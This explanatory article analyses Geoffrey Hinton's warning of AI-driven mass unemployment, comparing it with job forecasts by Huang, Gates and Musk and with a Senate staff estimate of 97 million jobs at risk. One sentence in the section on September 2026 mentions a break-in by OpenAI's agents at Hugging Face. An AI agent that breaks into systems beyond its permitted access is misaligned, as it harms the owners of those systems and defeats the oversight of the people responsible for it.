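# Hinton's warning of mass unemployment compared with the job predictions of Huang, Gates and Musk

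## What was said, and when

Geoffrey Hinton, a British computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies modern artificial intelligence (AI), has warned that AI will cause mass unemployment. Other prominent people in technology and politics have made predictions about AI and work that sound similar but concern different things, such as the number of jobs at risk, the length of the working week and whether people will need to earn a living. Hinton gave his warning in a conversation with Senator Bernie Sanders. On 16 August 2026, the American business magazine Fortune published *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right* (Fore, 2026), which presented the warning alongside forecasts by Jensen Huang, Bill Gates and Elon Musk.

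Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the risks of AI, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, argues that a handful of billionaires will control AI and keep its benefits. Huang runs Nvidia, the leading maker of the chips that AI systems run on. Gates co-founded Microsoft. Musk runs Tesla and SpaceX, through which he builds AI models and humanoid robots.

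Fore opened with the three businessmen's predictions: Huang expects AI to transform every job and probably to bring a four-day week, Gates thinks humans may soon not be needed "for most things", and Musk believes most people will not have to work at all in "less than 20 years". Fore then wrote that Hinton finds these predictions likely as well as plausible. Hinton's conversation was already nine months old, and the evidence that he approved all three forecasts is poor, but a reader could easily conclude that he had considered and approved them all in the summer of 2026.

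### An old conversation under a new date

Hinton and Sanders spoke at Georgetown University in Washington on the evening of Tuesday 18 November 2025. Later sections call this event the Georgetown conversation. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders had announced it for six o'clock that day in *Sanders and ‘Godfather of AI’ to Discuss the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, and the student newspaper The Georgetown Voice gives the same date in its report, *Do you think that is what Mr. Musk and Mr. Bezos had* (2025). The host institute's recap, GU Politics' *AI: The Promise and the Peril*, gives "Tuesday, November 19th", which must be a slip, since the Tuesday of that week was the 18th.

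Fortune's first report came sixteen days later, on 4 December, in *‘Godfather of AI’ says Bill Gates and Elon Musk are right* (Fore, 2025), which is nearly the same article as the August 2026 version. The conservative site Hot Air covered it on 5 December, and Fortune China (2025) carried it on 8 December. The August 2026 version gives the original date at its foot, but a day after it appeared, International Business Times UK's *'Godfather of AI' Warns Tech Firms Are Selling AI* (2026) presented the warning as current. Its summary placed the "massive unemployment" in "the coming decade", though Hinton's quoted words give no date.

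Fore changed little between December and August. The August version has the same quotations and no new remarks from any of the five men. In the headline, "Bill Gates and Elon Musk" became "billionaires like Elon Musk". Fore also replaced some relative time references with dates, changing "a recent discussion" to one of November 2025 and the year of Hinton's Nobel Prize from "last year" to 2024. But Senator Mark Warner's warning that unemployment among recent graduates could reach 25% "in the next two to three years" is unchanged, so anyone who counts from the August dateline will put his deadline about eight months too late.

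Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be*, reported a speech that Musk gave at the US-Saudi Investment Forum. The forum took place on 19 November 2025, according to the caption of an agency photograph in Prager (2025). Fortune reissues stories fairly often, and Rogelberg's article is now dated 19 January 2026, although a photo caption in it still places the forum "this week".

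Hinton told Sanders that "we can see clearly for a year or two" and no further, so anyone who wants to test what he said needs to know when he said it. That period ends between November 2026 and November 2027 if it is counted from the Georgetown conversation, but it would run well into 2028 if counted from the August story.

### Six claims and their dates

Taken apart, the story has six claims in it, because Huang makes two. Each concerns a different quantity.

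| Speaker | Claim, in brief | Date and occasion | Time horizon | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | "we will get massive unemployment caused by AI" | 18 November 2025, Georgetown conversation; he had used the phrase "massive unemployment" in September 2025 | None given | Unemployment |
| Sanders | AI and automation could displace nearly 100 million US jobs | October 2025, report | Ten years, to about 2035 | Jobs at risk |
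| Huang | AI will transform every job (Fortune's paraphrase) | Before 4 December 2025; Fortune names no occasion | None given | The content of jobs |
| Huang | A four-day week is likely (Fortune's paraphrase) | Before 4 December 2025; Fortune names no occasion | None given | Working hours |
| Gates | Humans will not be needed "for most things" | 4 February 2025, *The Tonight Show* | Usually reported as ten years, to about 2035 | The need for human labour |
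| Musk | AI and robotics will make working "optional" | 30 November 2025, *People by WTF* podcast | "less than 20 years", perhaps 10 or 15: about 2035 to 2045 | Income without work |

Gates made the remark on *The Tonight Show*, where he was promoting a memoir, after the host, Jimmy Fallon, asked whether people would still be needed. Laptop Mag's *Bill Gates says humans will not be needed for "most things"* reports that he continued, "Well, we'll decide", and gave baseball as his example. TheWrap's *Bill Gates Predicts We Won't Need Humans 'For Most Things'* quotes him as expecting "some things we reserve for ourselves". The quotation spread widely only in late March, after CNBC wrote it up.

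The ten-year timeframe for Gates's prediction is less certain than its wording. In the passage that TheWrap quotes, Gates applied "over the next decade" to expertise, saying that great medical advice and tutoring would become free and commonplace. The CNBC article, which also ran as NBC DFW's *Bill Gates: Within 10 years, AI will replace many doctors and teachers*, applied the decade to the whole prediction. That is a much stronger claim, because tutoring could be free by 2035 while many people were still needed to build houses and look after the old.

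Musk has said much the same thing for years but added a timeframe only later. In November 2023 he told Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, that there would come a point "where no job is needed" (Fortune, 2023). In May 2024 he told a conference in Paris that any job would be "optional", something like a hobby, but did not say when, according to Fortune (2024). He gave a horizon of 10 to 20 years in the forum speech of 19 November 2025. The phrase Fore quotes, "less than 20 years", comes from Musk's interview with the podcaster Nikhil Kamath. Fortune (2025) reported on 1 December that Musk had said it "yesterday", and a transcript at The Singju Post is dated 30 November. Musk's word in the interview was "optional". Fortune's paraphrase, that most humans "won't have to work at all", is close enough, though it omits the suggestion that people might choose to.

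### Which predictions Hinton endorsed

Musk gave his forum speech one day after the Georgetown conversation, and his podcast appeared twelve days after it, so Hinton cannot have been responding to either. Fore was writing four days after the podcast and probably used the newest version of a familiar Musk prediction, as reporters often do. But in the sentence that follows, Fore presents Hinton as judging a remark Musk had not yet made.

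Hinton said that two predictions Sanders put to him "are probably right", according to Briefly's *The godfather of AI doesn't think CEOs have thought about one big*, a digest of a Business Insider article. One was Gates's prediction that humans will not be needed for most things. The other, by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Fortune's sentence is therefore accurate about Gates, but it leaves out Amodei and includes Huang, whom Business Insider's account does not mention.

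Musk came up that evening as an investor. Combs (2025), in *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment*, reported the next day that Sanders asked Hinton whether Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and Larry Ellison were worried about massive unemployment. "They should be but I don't think they are," Hinton said, adding that many of them had not absorbed that unpaid workers buy no products. Musk predicts that machines will be able to do the work and that people will live well without wages. Hinton's answer is compatible with the first prediction, but he was complaining that the investors had given the second little thought, so his answer is hard to read as agreement with Musk.

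Sanders may also have read Hinton one of Musk's older statements. About a week after the event, in *The extraordinary opportunities and dangers that AI and robotics pose*, Sanders grouped Musk, Gates and Hinton together and asked what would become of workers if the three were "even half right". There he quoted Musk's 2024 statement about jobs as hobbies. The grouping of the three men therefore goes back at least to Sanders, and Fortune added Huang. For Sanders, it served the political argument that Congress ought to act if even the billionaires say the jobs will go.

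The word "likely" is also used somewhat loosely. In the passage Fore quotes, Hinton said that massive unemployment seems "very likely to a large number of people". He was reporting what many people think about unemployment, not about four-day weeks or optional work. In September 2025, as Fortune recounted in another story, he made the prediction himself, saying of AI that "it's going to create massive unemployment".

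Hinton's caution about the distant future complicates even his endorsement of Gates. Hot Air's *Can AI and Society As We Know It Coexist?* (2025) reproduces a passage in which Hinton compares forecasting to driving fast while looking in the rear-view mirror. He said that ten or fifteen years earlier, believers in neural networks would have thought a machine that answers any question in plain language was 30 to 50 years away. He concluded that whatever exists in ten years will not be what anyone expected. Given that view, his description of a ten-year prediction as "probably right" can only be a loose judgement about direction, not about the timetable.

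### August and September 2026

Some of the same men made news on the subject that summer, which made the reissued story easier to mistake for a new one. In August, Gates published an essay on the turbulence he expects from AI, and Huang responded publicly. *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription* (Etzioni, 2026) agreed with Gates that AI is displacing young workers first and eroding the tax base, but rejected two of his three remedies. On 30 August, Sanders endorsed Gates's warning on X, calling AI a "grave threat to jobs and the future of humanity", according to Benzinga's *Bernie Sanders Says Bill Gates Is Right About AI Posing 'Grave Threat'* (2026).

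Sanders and Hinton appeared together again at a closed Senate briefing on 16 September. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, announced an hour-long session for senators of both parties with Hinton, Max Tegmark (a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute) and the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The photograph at the top of Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, shows Hinton with journalists after he had addressed the senators. The occasion for the briefing was a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its announced subject was the danger of AI to humanity, so it is not a suitable 2026 source for the unemployment warning.

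### The terms in which the claims can be tested

Official statistics measure only some of the quantities in the table, and a prediction can come true in one series without changing another. A hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, where 600 have jobs and 25 are looking for one, illustrates this.

The labour force consists of people who are working or looking for work. If 600 out of 1,000 adults have jobs and another 25 are looking for one, the labour force is 625 people. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force without a job, which is 25 out of 625, or 4%. Labour-force participation is the share of all adults in the labour force, which is 625 out of 1,000, or 62.5%.

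If AI then eliminates 50 jobs and all 50 people look for new work, the unemployment rate triples to 12% and participation doesn't change. If all 50 give up looking instead, the labour force shrinks to 575. The unemployment rate is then 25 out of 575, or about 4.3%, only slightly above the original 4%, while participation drops to 57.5%. A test of Hinton's warning that relied on the unemployment rate alone could therefore miss the job losses he is worried about. He also gives no figure for "massive", so whoever runs the test has to choose a threshold and state it.

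The same arithmetic applies to Huang's four-day week. At 40 hours each, the town's 600 workers put in 24,000 hours a week. Suppose AI reduces the need to 19,200. If the town moves everyone to a 32-hour week, unemployment stays at 4%. If it instead keeps 480 people on 40 hours and dismisses 120, and all 120 look for work, the rate rises above 23%. Huang's prediction and Hinton's can thus start from the same fall in the demand for labour and differ over whether all workers share it through shorter hours or some lose their jobs.

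Whether demand falls at all depends on the difference between a task and a job. A task is one piece of work, and a job is one person's bundle of tasks. Suppose an office has ten bookkeepers, and each has ten tasks that take four hours a week apiece. If AI could do or speed up six of those tasks, the job's exposure, meaning the share of its tasks that AI could affect, is 60%. That doesn't necessarily mean any bookkeeper will lose their job.

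Suppose AI then fully takes over four tasks. That frees 16 hours per person and 160 across the office, the equivalent of four full-time jobs. The owner may dismiss four people. This is displacement, the loss of jobs or tasks to machines before counting new ones. If the owner also hires one person to check the AI's output, the net job change is minus three. Or the owner may find more clients and keep all ten bookkeepers, in which case every job changes but none is lost. Huang's first claim would be true either way. Hinton's would be true only if the net change across the whole economy were strongly negative, and he told Sanders he did not believe AI would create as many jobs as it replaces.

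Assessing Musk's claim requires a measure of who receives the income. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to employees as pay and benefits. If the town's 600 workers earn $50,000 each, they earn $30 million in total, which is 60% of a town income of $50 million. If AI raises the town's income to $60 million while pay stays flat, the labour share falls to 50%, although nobody has lost a job or taken a pay cut. The extra $10 million goes to the owners of firms, land and machines. For work to become optional in the sense used here, people must be able to live at an acceptable standard without wages. In this town, a good part of the $30 million not paid as wages would therefore have to reach residents who own little or nothing.

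## Hinton's argument for mass unemployment

Hinton made his case at Georgetown in conversation, but the accounts of the evening contain enough of it to set out in steps:

1. Companies are investing "roughly a trillion dollars" in data centres and chips.
2. "One of the main sources of money" to pay for this will be selling AI that does workers' jobs much more cheaply.
3. Once AI matches or surpasses human intelligence, it can do any job that people could do. That includes the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move to.
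4. AI will create some new jobs, but nowhere near as many as it eliminates.

Hinton concludes that AI will cause massive unemployment. The Hoya, another Georgetown student newspaper, reports his remarks about money. GU Politics reports his remark about AI doing any job, and Fore reports his concession about new jobs.

The two premises about money explain why companies would want to replace workers, but they don't show that the companies will succeed or that the workers will stay unemployed. Past technologies destroyed many jobs without causing lasting mass unemployment, so Hinton needs the other two premises to explain why displaced workers wouldn't find other jobs this time.

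Hinton's example was the call centre. According to GU Politics, he described its workers as cheap and under-trained, and AI as cheaper and more capable. Suppose a woman who answers questions about electricity bills loses her job to AI. In earlier waves of automation, she would probably have found other work, such as taking hotel bookings or handling insurance claims. Hinton argues that an AI that can deal with angry customers about their bills can probably do those jobs too, so she would lose those options as well.

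The example gives less support to the claim about "any job". Call-centre work consists of talking and typing, but the woman could still apply to a care home or a warehouse, where she would need her hands. An AI that answers telephones cannot do those jobs. To automate them too, companies would need capable and affordable robots.

### Earning back a trillion dollars

Hinton's figure of a trillion dollars is the right order of magnitude, judging by the announcements of the time. Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments*, gave forecasts of $360 billion in capital spending by Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon that year and $420 billion the next. OpenAI alone had announced $1 trillion of infrastructure deals within a few weeks. These numbers overlap and mix money spent with money promised, so they should not be added up.

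How much would customers have to pay each year for investors to get a trillion dollars back? The answer depends on a few assumptions:

- The equipment earns money for five years. Buildings last longer, but chips go out of date quickly.
- Investors want a return of 10% a year.
- Electricity, staff and research take 40 cents of every dollar of revenue.
- US employers spend about $16 trillion a year on pay and benefits for about 160 million employees, or $100,000 each.

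The standard formula for the yearly payment needed to repay a sum P over n years at a return r is P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n). Repaying a trillion dollars over five years at 10% takes $264 billion a year. Since only 60 cents of each dollar of revenue is left for investors, customers must pay $264 billion divided by 0.6, or about $440 billion a year, which is 2.7% of US employee pay. Over ten years, the revenue needed falls to $271 billion a year, or 1.7%.

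The losses would be larger than this, and closer to "massive unemployment", if AI is much cheaper than the workers, as Hinton said it would be. Each dollar of AI revenue would then replace more than a dollar of pay. If AI costs half as much as the people it replaces, $440 billion of revenue means $880 billion of lost pay, or 8.8 million jobs at the average rate. If it costs a fifth as much, the loss is $2.2 trillion, or 22 million jobs. Even more jobs would be lost if the people replaced earn less than average, as call-centre workers do.

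In the half-price case, the 8.8 million would add about five percentage points to the unemployment rate, similar to the effect of the 2007 to 2009 recession. That would be a serious loss of jobs, but the estimate rests on extreme assumptions: all the revenue comes from replacing workers, all those workers are American, and they all keep looking for work without finding any. AI companies sell to the whole world, and US pay is only part of the world's wage bill.

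The calculation changes a great deal at 2026 spending levels. Huang has put the build-out at a trillion dollars a year, counting energy and AI models as well as chips and data centres. His estimate covers more than Hinton's, and his company sells the chips, but if he is right, companies would be repaying several years' investments at once.

| Investment | Yearly revenue needed | As a share of US employee pay | Share of pay replaced if AI costs half as much as workers |
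|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion, once | $440 billion | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| $1 trillion a year for two years | $880 billion | 5.5% | 11% |
| $1 trillion a year for five years or more | $2.2 trillion | 13.7% | 27% |

The last row describes the fifth year and after. If employers replaced 27% of pay and nobody found new work, unemployment would be at least as bad as in the worst year of the Great Depression, when about a quarter of the US labour force had no job. The larger spending makes Hinton's reading of the companies' motives more persuasive. Investors could recover a single trillion dollars from fairly modest changes in how people work, but it is much harder to see how they could recover $2.2 trillion a year unless employers saved on labour.

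However, higher spending also makes it more likely that the investors, whose investment Hinton called a bet, will lose their money. Fore cites a November 2025 HSBC estimate that OpenAI would not make a profit until at least 2030 and might need more than $207 billion to support its growth. If customers never pay enough, the companies will have wasted a trillion dollars without replacing the workers. A financial crash might then cause unemployment, but not for the reason Hinton gives.

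### Revenue from higher output

At Georgetown, Hinton mentioned subscription fees as well as replacing workers as ways to earn the money back. The Hoya quotes him as first allowing that "you can get subscription fees", but Fore's Fortune article replaces those words with an ellipsis. Hinton had taken a harder line on Bloomberg television eighteen days earlier. Asked whether the investments could pay off without destroying jobs, he answered, "I believe that it can't", as Ma reported.

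The stronger version of the argument is difficult to defend if spending is only $1 trillion. Spread over 160 million US employees, $440 billion comes to about $2,750 each. An employer who spends $100,000 a year on a worker could recover that amount without cutting jobs if AI made the worker just under 3% more productive. At the 2026 rate of spending, the cost rises to nearly $14,000 per worker and the required gain to about 14%. That gain is large but not absurd for a technology that its makers expect to transform every office.

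Hinton has given healthcare as an example of AI paying for itself through higher output, and Fortune reports that he expects the field to escape the job losses. Storyboard18's *‘Godfather of AI’ Hinton predicts AI could unleash 'mass unemployment'* (2025) gives the reason: AI could multiply how much each doctor gets done, so patients would receive more care at no extra cost. People want far more medical care than they get, so more productive doctors would still have plenty of patients.

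The call centre is the opposite case. Suppose a new tool lets each agent handle twice as many calls. Customers don't want to call twice as often about an electricity bill, so the company needs half the agents and the rest lose their jobs, even though the vendor may have sold the tool as a way to help staff. Whether AI raises output or replaces labour therefore depends less on the software than on how much more of the product people will buy when it gets cheaper. Hinton's argument holds only if most of the economy resembles call centres rather than clinics, and he has not shown that it does.

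Hinton's own work is closer to the clinic example, because AI let him do more research and nobody lost a job. In an interview of 6 October 2026, he described asking GPT, OpenAI's language model, about an algorithm he had thought of 30 years earlier. *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a digest by the Chinese site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), reports that the AI designed the experiment, ran the code and returned results within minutes, a process that had once taken a week. Hinton still chose the problem and judged what the results meant, but research assistants who were paid to do that coding could lose work.

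### The "if" about human-level AI

Accounts of the Georgetown conversation differ on whether Hinton's prediction of unemployment depends on AI becoming at least as smart as people, a condition central to his argument. The Hoya quotes him as saying that people who lose their jobs "won't have other jobs to go to", with no condition. Combs quotes the same words followed by "if AI gets as smart as people or smarter". Futurism's *Godfather of AI Predicts Total Breakdown of Society*, which takes the quotation from Business Insider, puts a full stop after "go to" and makes the "if" clause part of the next sentence, about AI doing any job.

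The punctuation matters little, because the next sentence is Hinton's reason for the one before it. His only argument that displaced workers would find no other jobs assumes AI as capable as people. A reader who sees only The Hoya's version would mistake a conditional statement for an unconditional prediction.

Economists have a well-developed reply to the unqualified prediction of mass unemployment. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set it out in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). In their framework, automation affects the demand for labour in three ways. Machines take over tasks that people used to do, which lowers demand. Production becomes cheaper, which makes people richer and raises demand for labour in the remaining tasks. And new technology creates tasks that people are better placed to do, which also raises demand for labour. Spreadsheets, for example, took over much of the arithmetic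 in bookkeeping, but they also made it worthwhile to employ many more people to analyse budgets and compare business plans.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimated the size of these effects in the United States. Between 1947 and 1987, displacement by automation reduced the demand for labour by about half a percent a year, and new tasks raised it by about the same amount. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to about 0.7% a year, while the contribution of new tasks fell to about 0.35%. New tasks therefore kept appearing, but in the later period they offset only about half of the labour demand lost to automation, and no law of economics keeps the two in balance.

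Ma reports Hinton as saying that some economists point to the jobs earlier technologies created, but that it is not clear to him that AI will do the same. At Georgetown, he argued that AI differs in kind from those technologies. A spreadsheet could add up a budget but not analyse it, so people did the analysis. An AI as capable as a person could do the analysis from the first day. The new tasks that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe help workers only because people have an advantage in them. If Hinton's condition holds and AI becomes as capable as people, that advantage disappears, and the history of spreadsheets and tractors is a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs.

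Even then, his conclusion doesn't quite follow, because limited computing power could keep an AI that can do every job from doing them all. If a data centre earns $50 an hour designing drugs and $5 an hour keeping accounts, its owner will use it to design drugs and leave the accounts to people. This is an example of what economists call comparative advantage, where a worker who is worse at everything can still find employment doing whatever the better worker has no time for. But this protects workers only while computing power is scarce, and companies are spending a trillion dollars to make it less scarce. It also doesn't guarantee anyone a decent wage. Once AI will keep accounts for $5 an hour, human bookkeepers have to match that price or find other work.

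Many workers would leave, and those who gave up looking for work would lower labour-force participation without raising the unemployment rate. Those who stayed would count as employed, but at very low pay. Either outcome would be a disaster for workers, yet official statistics might not show massive unemployment.

If AI falls short of human ability, the claim that new jobs will fall far short of those lost depends on how fast jobs disappear and how fast new ones appear. Suppose automation eliminates 3% of jobs a year and new tasks add 2%. After ten years, the economy has about 10% fewer jobs. If new tasks add 3%, the number of jobs stays the same. Hinton has given neither rate, but he thinks AI is improving very fast. That is a reason to expect losses to exceed gains for a while, since companies can install software faster than people can retrain. But this argument is weaker than the one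 about human-level AI, and it supports a prediction of a painful transition better than one of permanent joblessness.

### Whether unpaid workers would leave products unsold

Hinton also thinks investors have missed a flaw in their plan. Combs quotes him as saying that "if the workers don't get paid, there will be nobody to buy their ...". Taken literally, this claim is too strong. When a company stops paying a worker and keeps producing the same goods, the money goes to someone else through higher profits, payments to the AI supplier or lower prices. Demand then depends on whether the people who receive the money spend it.

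In the same hypothetical town, 600 workers earn $50,000 each, or $30 million of the town's $50 million income. Suppose AI replaces 300 of them, output stays the same and, for simplicity, the AI costs nothing. Wages fall by $15 million and the owners' income rises by the same amount. The displaced workers used to spend all their pay, but the owners, who already have most of what they want, spend only $6 million of their gain. Shops and firms are left with $9 million of unsold goods and services, and they may dismiss more people.

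Several things could fill the gap. The owners might invest the other $9 million in buildings or machines, which would give work to the people who make them. The town might tax the $9 million and pay each displaced worker $30,000 a year. Or firms might cut prices until the remaining customers bought more. None of this happens automatically. Owners will not keep building factories forever if few people can buy their products, though they might build data centres or rockets for a long time. Taxes need a political majority. And if the owners' spending filled the gap, the town would produce fewer family cars and more yachts.

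Hinton's worry is therefore reasonable as a warning about demand, provided that owners save much of their gains and governments do nothing. It also explains why companies might replace workers anyway, since each company gains from replacing its own even if all of them lose when everyone does it. In October 2025 Amazon announced 14,000 layoffs, which its chief executive, Andy Jassy, attributed to culture and not to AI. The savings went to Amazon, but the spending that those workers cut back was spread over supermarkets, landlords, car dealers and thousands of other businesses.

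But this conflicts with the argument about investment. If customers disappear, employers have less reason to buy AI, and the companies that built the data centres will not earn their trillion dollars back. If Hinton says that investors' bet on mass replacement may ruin their own market, he can't also use their expected profits as evidence that the replacement will happen. His conclusion doesn't depend on lost customers anyway, because if the government taxed the owners and supported everyone else, sales could hold up while millions had no job.

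Hinton seems to accept that much depends on politics. He told Bloomberg that the problem lies in "how we organize society" rather than in AI itself, and in September 2025 he blamed the expected unemployment and the "huge rise in profits" on the capitalist system. At Georgetown he said that the investors had not thought through the "massive social disruption" that very high unemployment would bring. State payments could keep shops in business, but they wouldn't necessarily prevent that disruption, because work gives people more than an income.

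### How much of the warning survives the hedges

Hinton weakened his warning in two ways in the Georgetown conversation. He attributed the forecast to others with the phrase "to a large number of people", and he compared forecasting to driving in fog, where a driver sees well for 100 yards and nothing at 200. Fore quotes him as concluding that "10 years out, we have no idea what's going to happen."

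The first hedge is less serious, since Hinton had already made the prediction himself and nothing he told Sanders suggests he had changed his mind. If anything, his confidence varies with the occasion. In September he was certain, in October he said it was "not clear" to him that AI would create jobs as earlier technologies had, and in November he attributed the claim to other people.

Hinton's statement that he has "no idea" what will happen in ten years is a bigger problem, because he cannot also say that mass unemployment is very likely by then. He might still expect it within the year or two that he can see clearly, but he did not say that it would come so soon. Between two and ten years ahead, his view only becomes less clear. Taken literally, the two statements leave no period for which he can confidently forecast mass unemployment.

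On a more charitable reading, Hinton does not seem to doubt that the condition in his argument will come true. In the passage that Hot Air transcribes, he told Sanders that nearly all the experts who understand AI believe it will become smarter than people. He can't predict when that will happen or what the world will look like by then.

Hinton's story about the believers in neural networks who did not foresee today's chatbots also gives more reason to fear early arrival than to relax, because they underestimated progress. But Hinton has overestimated it too, most famously in 2016, when he expected AI to make radiologists unnecessary within a few years. And a system may reach some level of ability long before employers reorganise their work around it.

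The conditional claim still holds: if AI can do any job as well as people and more cheaply, displaced workers will struggle to find new ones. Governments also have reason to prepare for mass unemployment without being certain it will happen. But the unconditional forecast is not justified. Fore mentions that Hinton wanted people to treat all predictions, including his own, with heavy scepticism, but a headline that he "predicts mass unemployment is on its way" conveys little of that scepticism.

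Hinton claimed to see the short term clearly, and he called it "probably right" that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, as Amodei of Anthropic had predicted. But by July 2026 Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, was writing that he saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026). This does not refute Amodei's prediction, which had a longer horizon than eight months, but nothing massive had yet appeared in the period Hinton thought he could see clearly.

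### What Hinton has said about jobs since

Hinton made his most specific forecast for 2026 on CNN on 28 December 2025. He said AI could already replace jobs in call centres and would become able to replace "many other jobs" in the coming year. Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get*, reports that Hinton based this on a trend in which the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need, doubles about every seven months. Hinton expected that in a few years AI would handle software projects that take a month of labour, and that "very few people" would be needed for them.

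The arithmetic roughly supports "a few years". A working month is about 160 hours, so an AI that can complete a five-hour task needs five doublings to complete a month-long one. At seven months per doubling, that takes 35 months. Starting from a one-hour task, it takes a little over four years. Both the trend and Hinton's forecast for 2026 are about what AI can do. AI could gain the ability to replace many jobs in 2026 without employers having replaced them by December, so a low unemployment rate at the end of the year would not prove him wrong. Even if AI can complete month-long tasks, very few software engineers will be needed only if people do not want a great deal more software once it becomes cheap.

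According to 虎嗅网's summary of the interview of 6 October 2026, he said the first work to go would be tasks with clear inputs and outputs done mainly on a computer, such as junior programming, data analysis and sorting documents. Human value would shift towards choosing problems, exercising judgement in a particular field, taking responsibility for complicated decisions and dealing with people in person. This argument is more detailed than the Georgetown one and considerably milder, because it leaves people with work that AI does not do. It also raises a problem with training, because senior staff usually learn judgement by doing junior work. If AI takes that work, companies may run short of people with that judgement.

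Hinton warned of mass unemployment again in an interview with the Guardian published on 3 November, a year after the Georgetown event. *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton* (Booth, 2026) opens with his remark that humanity might turn out to have been better off without AI. In the Chinese translation on the portal Sina, Hinton says that people will learn within a decade, perhaps sooner, whether they can manage the risks of AI and enjoy the great abundance it could bring. If they fail, he expects a huge gap between rich and poor, serious cultural problems, mass unemployment and a society torn apart. He is hopeful on the whole and thinks people are still in control and may well make the effort required.

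Hinton now presents unemployment as one possible result of failure, whereas in September 2025 he said it was going to happen. The decade he mentions is when people will know the outcome, and he gave no unemployment rate or number of lost jobs for it. He was more specific about accidents. Booth reports that he expects AI could cause a large one this year or next, such as a temporary shutdown of financial or power systems.

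## Sanders's estimate of 100 million jobs at risk

Hinton gave no number for the jobs he expects AI to eliminate. Sanders's number comes from his minority staff on the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee, where he is the senior member of the minority party. In *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, the staff estimated that AI and automation could replace 97 million US jobs over ten years. They issued the report on 6 October 2025, six weeks before the Georgetown conversation.

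### From task lists to 97 million jobs

The staff started from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that describes occupations and the tasks they involve. They found detailed task lists for 774 occupations, with 15,638 tasks in all. O*NET classes 11,905 of these tasks as core and the rest as supplemental. The calculation then had four steps:

1. The staff asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to rate whether AI or automated machines could do each task within ten years. The possible answers were no, yes with a human in the loop, partially, and fully.
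2. They combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, giving core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones.
3. They converted each score into a percentage of employees displaced.
4. They multiplied that percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and added up the results.

The staff don't say how many points each answer earned or how they converted scores into percentages, but the method works roughly as follows for an invented occupation with a million workers, four core tasks and two supplemental ones. In this example, a task earns one point if machines could do it fully, half a point if they could do it partially or with human help, and nothing otherwise. Core tasks count double, so the maximum is ten points. If GPT-4.1 rates two core tasks and one supplemental task as fully automatable, and one core task as partially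 automatable, the occupation scores six. If the percentage of jobs lost is simply the score divided by the maximum, the estimate is 60%, or 600,000 jobs.

These are some of the largest losses in the staff's results:

| Occupation | Jobs replaced over ten years | Share of the occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Fast food and counter workers | 3.31 million | 89% |
| Customer service representatives | 2.46 million | 83% |
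| Labourers and hand movers of freight and stock | 2.44 million | 81% |
| Retail salespersons | 2.37 million | 62% |
| General and operations managers | 1.72 million | 47% |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 1.58 million | 80% |
| Registered nurses | 1.31 million | 40% |
| Heavy truck drivers | 1.03 million | 47% |
| Accountants and auditors | 0.99 million | 64% |
| Software developers | 0.92 million | 54% |

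The total is about 60% of the country's 160 million employees. The 20 occupations with the largest losses account for a third of it, and the rest comes from hundreds of smaller occupations that the staff don't list.

The staff report each loss down to the individual worker (3,310,372 fast food workers, for example), but the calculation is much rougher. They also seem to have counted some people twice. They expect 40% of home health aides (1,574,601) and 25% of personal care aides (973,098) to lose their jobs. Those figures imply about 3.9 million workers in each occupation, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes one employment figure of about that size for the two together. Correcting the error would take between 1 and 1.6 million jobs off the total.

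### Exposure, displacement, net job change and unemployment

The third step is the weakest, because it turns a score for tasks into a number of lost jobs. The score measures only exposure, and a task can be exposed to AI but still need a human involved.

The roughly 3 million customer service representatives, for example, have an exposure of 83%. The staff treat this as displacement and conclude that 2.46 million of them will lose their jobs. But employers might keep more people than this implies to handle complaints and unusual cases, or offer customers more help because each call costs less. If employers cut 1 million jobs, displacement would be 1 million rather than 2.46 million.

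If employers also create 700,000 jobs elsewhere that would not have existed without AI, the net loss is 300,000 jobs. If 100,000 people then retire or go back to college and stop looking for work, the number of unemployed rises by 200,000. It could rise by more than 300,000, at least for a while, if the new jobs are in other cities or need skills the displaced workers lack. An exposure of 83% is therefore compatible with 200,000 more unemployed people or with more than 2 million.

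### The losses compared with normal job turnover

If the 97 million losses came evenly over ten years, they would average about 808,000 a month. US employers laid off or discharged 1.567 million people in October 2026, according to Carter (2026), in *Job Market*. They hired 5.365 million, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026). The projected monthly losses are about half of October's layoffs and discharges and 15% of its hires. At October's pace, there would be 188 million layoffs and discharges in ten years, nearly twice the staff's total, although many people would lose a job more than once.

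This comparison understates the loss of 97 million jobs, because most hires fill a job that somebody has just left. Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026) puts total separations, which include people who quit or retired, at 5.2 million. Hires exceeded separations by only about 200,000. If AI eliminated another 808,000 jobs a month and nothing else changed, employment would shrink by about 600,000 a month. The United States lost jobs at that rate or faster for about half a year during the 2007 to 2009 recession, while the losses in the staff's scenario would continue for ten years.

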